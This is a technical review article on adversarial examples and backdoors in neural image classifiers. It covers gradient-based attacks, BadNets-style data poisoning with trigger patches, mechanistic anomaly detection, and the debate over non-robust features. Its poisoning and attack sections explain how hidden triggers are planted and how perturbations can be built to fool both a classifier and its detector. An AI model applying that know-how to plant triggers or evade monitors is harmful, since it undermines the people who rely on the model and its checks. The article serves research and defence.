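# Adversarial examples as naturally arising hidden triggers in trained networks

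## Adversarial examples, backdoors, and what it means for a mechanism to be hidden

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by running a search, so that a trained neural network gives a wrong answer although a person sees no relevant change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after experiments on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. AlexNet then labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They found a close adversarial example for every starting image on every network they tried. The weakness arose from ordinary training on clean data, without anyone putting it there.

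A backdoor causes a similar switch in behaviour, but on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a modification to a model that makes the model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. The trigger is the input, or the pattern added to an input, that switches on the altered behaviour. According to the paper, adversarial examples "can be thought of as backdoor triggers", but the attacker chooses something different in each case. Someone planting a backdoor looks for a changed model whose outputs match the original's almost everywhere, while someone making an adversarial example leaves the model alone and looks for an input close to the original input.

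A hidden mechanism is a part of a network's computation that changes its behaviour on some inputs and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Adversarial examples and backdoors are both candidates, but how well each fits this definition depends on how it works.

### Finding an adversarial example with the gradient

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies these pictures receives 3,072 numbers. It computes a probability for each class and answers with the most probable one. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label $y$ of picture $x$, given the network's weights $\theta$. The loss is low when the network gives the true label a high probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights,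 which lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ now holds one number per colour value: a positive number means that raising this value would raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues had used a slow optimisation to find the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

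$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In a single step, it changes every colour value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss for the correct answer. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead moves each value in the direction that reduces the loss for that answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, cautions that the method is designed for speed and does not find the smallest change that would work.

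Here the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single colour value (a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change). The usual budget for CIFAR-10, also used by the public leaderboard RobustBench, is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the range. The attacker then feeds the altered picture back into the network and reads the new answer. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and made the network GoogLeNet label a picture of a panda "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

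Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough with a unit that only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of $n$ values shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift pushes the sum the same way, and the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about $96m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size their typical total is under $2m$. With more input values, a coordinated change can have a larger effect while each shift stays tiny. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error under this attack, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

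The gap between random and searched-for changes also shows up in full networks. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. But the linear account is probably incomplete. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original picture, and the link to that gradient weakened as the maximum allowed perturbation grew.

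For that reason, most attacks now use projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attack with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8. A single step can be enough to fool an undefended network. Their undefended classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, got 99.2% of clean images right but only 6.4% after one gradient-sign step at ε = 0.3. Networks built to resist attacks do far better, but they are still less accurate under attack than on clean images. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

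### Planting a backdoor with a patch

Many people download trained networks or pay someone else to train them, and *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies how an attacker could exploit this. Its simplest attack uses the MNIST digits. The attacker copies some of the training images and brightens a pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the real data. Each copy gets a false label, such as the next digit up. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set and trains the usual network. This data poisoning leaves the network's architecture unchanged, so the same layers have to learn both to classify digits and to detect the added pixels.

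Poisoned networks learn both the correct labels for clean images and the attacker's labels for images with the patch. When the attacker labeled each patched digit as the next digit, the poisoned network's error on clean test images averaged 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained one. A buyer who checks the network on clean held-out images therefore has no reason to reject it. On images with the patch, the network gave the attacker's label 99.44% of the time. A second network, trained on American traffic signs, classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. It also classified a photograph of a stop sign with a real Post-it on it as a speed limit, with 95% confidence.

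Gu and colleagues then examined the networks' activations, the numbers their internal layers compute while processing an input. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the patch. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after the later layers were retrained on Swedish signs, where the sticker cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The planted trigger's effect was therefore visible in a small part of the network, but Gu and colleagues found these neurons by comparing activations on clean and triggered images, which only someone who already has the trigger can do.

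### Whether an output arises for the normal reason

When a network answers "speed limit", the answer doesn't show whether the network responded to the sign or to the sticker. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), a 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will record over the next hour. If the model predicts a picture of a diamond, the real one may still be there, or a thief may swap it for a fake between two frames or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in every case, and correct, so the owner can't tell the cases apart by checking the model's accuracy.

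Christiano proposes gathering situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, then finding an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in them. For a new input, one then asks whether the diamond appears "for the normal reason" or for some other reason. He applies this test even to a thief who leaves a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. Normally, the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms hold their arrangement against small disturbances. In the theft, someone engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement, so the usual explanation does not apply, even though the final scene is identical.

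More generally, mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces for different reasons than those at work on trusted inputs. Christiano considers a function $f$ (the model plus some property of its output), a dataset on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and a new input $x^*$. He asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the dataset. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can handle an ordinary-looking input abnormally or a strange one in the usual way.

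In practice, the dataset is a trusted set of inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use this set to define normal behavior. Their example is a network that can answer "airplane" because of either airplane features or a checkerboard trigger. A common approach uses the model's activations. The experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) record a language model's activations on trusted prompts and fit a detector to their distribution, so that unusual activations get a high score.

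Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, so if one input in a million carries a trigger, a detector with an excellent AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms.

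Mechanistic anomaly detection is attractive because nobody has to understand the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this point, but adds that one must still be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism inside a network. Christiano conceded in 2022 that he had no adequate notion of "explanation". Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, writes that the field also has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Researchers therefore rely on test cases. Backdoors are popular because the experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger. Jenner suggests that adversarial examples may be the better test in one respect, because poisoning explicitly trains in the bad behaviour, whereas the worry about a model that behaves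 well until it is deployed is about behaviour that no one trained.

The difficulty of the defender's job also depends on what the defender is given. In static detection, the defender has only the finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor or other hidden mechanism. In run-time detection, the defender also has a particular input and must decide whether it triggers the mechanism. Christiano expected the run-time task to be "radically easier". Christiano and colleagues built their 2024 theory around run-time detection because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in the static setting.

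### Four senses of "hidden"

People who call a mechanism hidden may mean that it never shows up in test data, that people cannot see what triggers it, that it is hard to find even with full access to the weights, or that it is hard to recognise while it is operating. A mechanism can be hidden in some of these senses but not others, and the senses that apply to adversarial examples may differ from those that apply to backdoors.

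Test data miss both backdoors and adversarial examples. The BadNets figures show this for the backdoor's trigger patch, which never appears in clean held-out images. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

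Whether people can see an adversarial perturbation depends mostly on its budget. At 8/255 a viewer will normally notice nothing. At 0.25 on MNIST the change is plainly visible, but the image still counts as an adversarial example because people can easily read the digit. A Post-it note used as a backdoor trigger is also visible, but it looks as though it shouldn't matter. Keenan and colleagues mention later backdoors with imperceptible triggers, so both adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers can be invisible to people.

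Adversarial examples and backdoors differ much more when the defender has access to the weights. One gradient calculation is often enough to produce an adversarial example for an undefended network. The defender has no similarly quick way to find a backdoor's secret patch, because they do not know what to search for. However, a defender who finds an adversarial example still learns little about which part of the computation is responsible. They also learn little about that particular network, because ordinary training gives nearly all networks the same weakness.

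It is harder to predict whether a detector can recognise the mechanism at run time. A fixed patch may activate the same neurons every time, which a detector could pick up. But a gradient search usually produces a new perturbation for each image, and an attacker who knows the defence can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. An adversarial example may also have no separate mechanism to recognise. In the poisoned traffic-sign network, certain neurons respond only to the sticker, but in a cleanly trained network, the computation that misclassifies the altered panda may be the same one that classifies ordinary pandas correctly.

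## Training on images that look mislabelled: the non-robust features experiment of 2019

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provide the main evidence that adversarial examples work through a network's ordinary computation, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct label. Ordinary training picks up these patterns because they help the network classify images, and an adversarial perturbation reverses them. Earlier explanations had mostly blamed overfitting or the large number of input values. If overfitting were the only cause, adversarial examples might disappear as networks improved.

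### Useful features and robustly useful features

The definitions assume two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature ρ-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

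It is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and the infimum gives the worst case for each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even at $\gamma = 0$. It predicts the label on clean data, but an attacker can change the inputs so that, on average, it correlates negatively with the label.

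Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. The first, $x_1$, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The second, $x_2$, is only +0.1 or −0.1 but matches the label's sign 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of those of $x_1$. The rescaled features are $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 10x_2$. The usefulness of $f_1$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that of $f_2$ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

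Now let an attacker shift each number by up to ε = 0.2. For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a formula for what remains. If $f(x) = a^{\top}x / \lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$, where $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$, the robust usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

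The term $\lVert a \rVert_*$ is the most that a perturbation of norm 1 can change $a^{\top}x$. For a feature that depends on a single number, the penalty is ε divided by that number's standard deviation. Subtracting it gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for $f_1$ and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 for $f_2$, so $f_2$ is more useful than $f_1$ but not robust at all.

A classifier that weights each feature by its usefulness predicts the sign of $0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2$. When the features disagree, it follows $f_2$, so it is right on 95% of clean inputs, and no other rule does better. But the attacker can move a typical positive input from (1, 0.1) to (0.8, −0.1), which changes the score to 0.64 − 0.9 = −0.26. The same attack works on every input, so accuracy falls to zero. A classifier that used only $x_1$ would be 90% accurate with or without the attack. Ordinary training measures only the fit to clean data, where ignoring $x_2$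 lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

### Relabelling each image as the attacker's target

To test whether real images contain features like $x_2$, Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They gave every training image a target class, chosen either at random or by taking the next class on the list, so that cat images were assigned "deer" and dog images "frog". They then ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on each image to make the ResNet classify it as the target, and stored the altered image with the target as its label.

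The change to each image was limited to 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of that size shifts each value by about 2.3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary test images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with a limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

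| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had learned from the visible content of the "next class" set would label a test picture of a cat as a deer. The network actually trained on this set gave such shifted labels only 16.2% of the time and the true label 43.7% of the time, even though every label in its training set would look wrong to a person. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy.

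In the toy example, the attack turns (1, 0.1) into (0.8, −0.1), and the new label is −1. Only the second number now has the same sign as the label, so a learner that relies on it will classify clean inputs correctly, while one that relies on the first number will give them the wrong label.

The argument requires that the perturbation carry no visible clue to the new label, and this condition is not entirely met with random targets. The attack also pushes $x_1$ slightly towards the target, and since $x_1$ otherwise has no relation to a random label, a learner can use even a slight push to predict that label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images. That is a lower bound on the leak, because more complicated robust features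 could also contribute. Trained on the next-class set, the same classifier got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, because the visible features in that set strongly indicate the original class and a small push cannot reverse this. The 43.7% from the next-class set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-target set.

A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the next-class set by attacking a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples that are recomputed as the network learns). Such a network should have few non-robust features for the attack to flip. The fresh network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned roughly what a person would learn from those pictures.

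One commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its mistakes, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues partly accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). The experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network must be learning the same features as the old one rather than copying its weights. If those features did not predict labels on real images, the new network would fail on the test set.

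### Filtering a data set to keep the robust features

The converse experiment tries to take the non-robust features out. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and wrote $g(x)$ for the activations in its second-to-last layer, which are the features that its final decision uses. For every training image $x$ they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps to solve

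$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The robust network represents $x_r$ much as it represents $x$, and $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the random starting image, so it should not help a learner predict the label. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with $g$ taken from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples.

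| Training method and data (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

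Changing the data but not the training method raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is partly a property of the data set. This conclusion depends on the attack being strong enough, since a weak attack would make the network look more robust than it is. To check this, they tried up to 2,500 gradient steps and a second type of attack, and accuracy fell by no more than two points.

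The stronger claim, that the filtered images contain almost only robust features, has held up less well. It assumes that the optimisation does not change features the robust network ignores, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built their own filtered CIFAR-10 sets and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When the attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.37%.

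Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that the effect depends heavily on the attack budget. At 3/255, their network trained on filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 3.7% for ordinary training and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. When they filtered the data again, using this network to supply $g$, the resulting images resembled the non-robust set. The network had apparently rebuilt non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. The filtering experiment still shows that training data affect robustness, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

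### Vulnerability without any mistake in training

If non-robust features predict labels on new, clean images, a network that learns them has done what its training asked of it. Ilyas and colleagues add a case they can solve exactly, in which the learner makes no error of any kind. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, and ordinary training recovers both the mean and the covariance perfectly. An attacker may move each input but pays a price for distance, set by a constant $C$. The extra loss that the attacker causes is

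$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the data along the $i$-th of $d$ independent directions. With two directions of variance 1 and $C = 4$, the extra loss is about 1.6. If the same total variance is split as 1.7 and 0.3, it is about 35, nearly all of it from the narrow direction. A perfect learner treats a small step along that direction as a large difference, because in the data it is one, whereas the attacker pays for it as a small step. For a fixed total variance, the loss is lowest when all directions have equal variance.

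In this model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance implied by the data and the one used to limit the attacker. The attacker's limit stands in for what people notice, but ordinary training does not take it into account. Nothing in that training therefore favours ears and tails over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" equally well. This is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

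Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge in their replies that a network will not necessarily learn the useful non-robust features in a data set, and that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

### Why adversarial examples transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately, even on different data or with a different architecture. Vulnerable features in the data would explain this, because separately trained networks would tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that flips them for one network would flip them for the others. It would be odd for accidental flaws particular to each network to produce the same result.

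Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images made by attacking a ResNet-50. They used each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set to estimate how readily it learns the ResNet's non-robust features. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool, as predicted, though five data points are weak evidence of a correlation.

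Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred readily between three different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture when one had learned from labels and the other without them. The weaknesses two networks share seem to depend more on the training task than on the architecture.

### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

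In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. The comment that did most to narrow its claims was by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He suspected that ordinary gradient attacks pick up predictive features because the gradient towards "plane" naturally includes things like a bluer background. So he built an attack that avoids them. Besides the network $f$ under attack, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ that differ only in their random starting weights, and minimised

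$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. With a budget of 8/255 per colour value, this attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images, about as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. But it made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

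Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A fresh network trained on images from the ordinary attack scored 23.7% on the true labels. Another trained on images from his own attack scored 2.5% and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. His perturbations contained nothing useful for classifying real images, so the network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues later reproduced both results, with true-label scores of 33.4% for the ordinary attack and 7.8% for Nakkiran's.

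In Nakkiran's second example, each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The images have no invisible features to exploit. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image. The same network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so in this example the vulnerability came from overfitting.

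In reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that repairing the bugs will not be enough, because the useful features will remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks, and that training on them does not teach a network to classify ordinary images, as their account of transfer predicts. Their other argument is weaker. They said that predictive features cannot be a minor by-product of the attack, because their network's predictions matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with the per-colour budget, the ordinary attack reversed this result, with 23.7% matching the true labels and 40.4% the shifted ones. Which signal has more influence on the network evidently depends on the details of the attack.

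The definitions also drew criticism. Nakkiran considers them vacuous, since for any robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Goh points out that a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede the point about the definition, but their next-class experiment rules out such blends as the explanation. If the features were such blends, an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

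Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the altered images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. An example counted as a bug of the attacked network if the other four networks' outputs hardly changed. By the loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at a perturbation budget of 1/255, falling to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, while nearly all perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255 exploit features that other networks share.

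The bugs were also easier to repair. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly with little increase in the loss. At 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, robust accuracy remained below 1%. This is close to what Engstrom and colleagues had predicted about fixing bugs alone.

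### How useful non-robust features are elsewhere

Most of the early evidence came from small photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, with a budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from the leak that Goh measured.

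Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to make a network do without these features. This lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on versions of the test images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage. The non-robust features helped on test images from the same source as the training images, but failed under ordinary damage that no attacker had designed. *Natural Jammers* (2026) similarly reports that robust networks do better than standard ones on one set of unmodified test photographs, apparently because non-robust features mislead the standard networks.

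The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on the training task. Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust image sets from networks trained on labels, then trained new networks on them by several methods, including contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly. They scored each set by dividing the accuracy of networks trained on it by the accuracy of networks trained on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 when the new network learned from labels but only 0.074 under contrastive learning. The robust images scored 0.880 with labels and 0.775 under contrastive learning. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels also transferred poorly.

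Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare these features to a backdoor pattern, which also predicts a label without meaning anything. The comparison is only partly right, because a backdoor pattern predicts the label as a result of someone adding it to the training set, while the non-robust features in these experiments predict the labels of unmodified test images.

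Some researchers have recently looked for these features inside the network. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Gorton and Lewis showed in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit this overlap and that adversarial training reduces it. The 2026 paper proposes that adversarial training reduces the overlap by making the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent. On a synthetic data set with a known list of robust and non-robust features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Nobody has such a list for photographs, so the explanation is harder to check there.

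## How training on clean data builds the weakness: a theorem and a small model

Ilyas and colleagues found fragile patterns in photographs that help to predict the label, so a network can become more accurate by using them. But this cannot be the whole explanation if a robust network would be just as accurate. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) prove, for small networks and idealised data, that gradient training can produce a fragile network even then. Another explanation starts from superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

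### Two networks that fit the same data

Both papers study networks with a single hidden layer and two classes:

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

Hidden neuron $j$ multiplies the input by its weights $w_j$ and adds a bias $b_j$. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network classifies $x$ as +1 or −1 according to the sign of $N(x)$, so neurons with positive $v_j$ push the classification toward +1 and neurons with negative $v_j$ push it toward −1.

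Vardi and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. Each input has $d = 10{,}000$ values, and there are 10,000 training points. Point $i$ has the value 100 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, so every point has length $\sqrt{d} = 100$, and any two points are at right angles and about 141 apart. The first 5,000 points have the label +1 and the rest have −1.

One network that fits these points has one neuron per point, with $w_j = 2x_j/d$, $b_j = -1$ and $v_j$ equal to the label. Each neuron's input is 2 − 1 = 1 on its own point and −1 on every other point, so it is active only on its own point. Since $w_j$ has length 0.02, an attacker has to move a point by at least 50 to turn its neuron off or to turn any other neuron on.

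Halving all the weights $w_j$ and setting the biases to zero gives a new network with exactly the same outputs on the training points, because each neuron still receives 1 on its own point and now receives 0 on the others. But 0 is the threshold, so a tiny increase in input activates these neurons. Suppose an attacker takes a positive point and adds 0.04 in each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative points. Each negative neuron then outputs only 0.0004, but together they subtract 2, and the network's output drops from 1 to −1. The change has length 2.83, compared with the 50 that the first network can withstand.

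### The pull towards small weights

Gradient training tends towards networks like the second one. The theorems assume either the exponential loss, which is the sum of $e^{-yN(x)}$ over the training points, or the closely related logistic loss, and neither ever reaches zero. If a network already classifies every point correctly, doubling all its weights and biases multiplies its output by four, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions converge.

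Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, had already worked out where the proportions settle. They assume gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, its weights approach, apart from their overall scale, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

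Here $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases, and $y_iN(x_i)$ is the margin of point $i$. The problem is to find the smallest weights that still give every training point a margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to finding the largest margin at a fixed size of weights. A KKT point is a setting of $\theta$ that meets the first-order conditions for this problem, but it may not be the true minimum. Researchers call training's pull toward such points an implicit bias because the loss contains no term that rewards small weights.

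In the example, the squared weights and biases of the robust network add up to 20,004, and those of the fragile network to 10,001. The real gap is larger, because multiplying every $w_j$ by 10 and dividing every $v_j$ by 10 reduces the fragile network's sum to 200 without changing any output. Such rescaling barely reduces the robust network's sum, because its biases of −1 make up half the total. These biases also keep its neurons inactive on other points, so the pull towards small weights works directly against the biases that make the network robust.

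The result goes against intuition from linear classifiers, where the smallest weights with a given margin also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. With a hidden layer, the margin is still measured relative to the size of the weights, but it no longer matches distance in the input space.

### A single direction that flips every point

The fragile network above is only an illustration, and training need not end there. To cover every possible end point, Vardi and colleagues use the first-order conditions, which force each neuron's weights to be a combination of training points:

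$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is nonnegative, and it is zero for points whose margin exceeds 1. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on point $i$, 0 if it is inactive, and a value between 0 and 1 at the threshold. If a neuron pushes the output toward the positive class, its weight vector therefore includes positive points with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign. The signs are reversed for a neuron that pushes toward the negative class.

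Let $u = \sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the positive training points minus the sum of the negative ones. If all points are at right angles and have length $\sqrt{d}$, then

$$w_j^{\top}u = d\, v_j \sum_i \lambda_i s_{ij}$$

This has the same sign as $v_j$ for every neuron that responds to anything. So moving an input a short way along $-u$ lowers the pre-activation of every positive neuron and raises that of every negative one.

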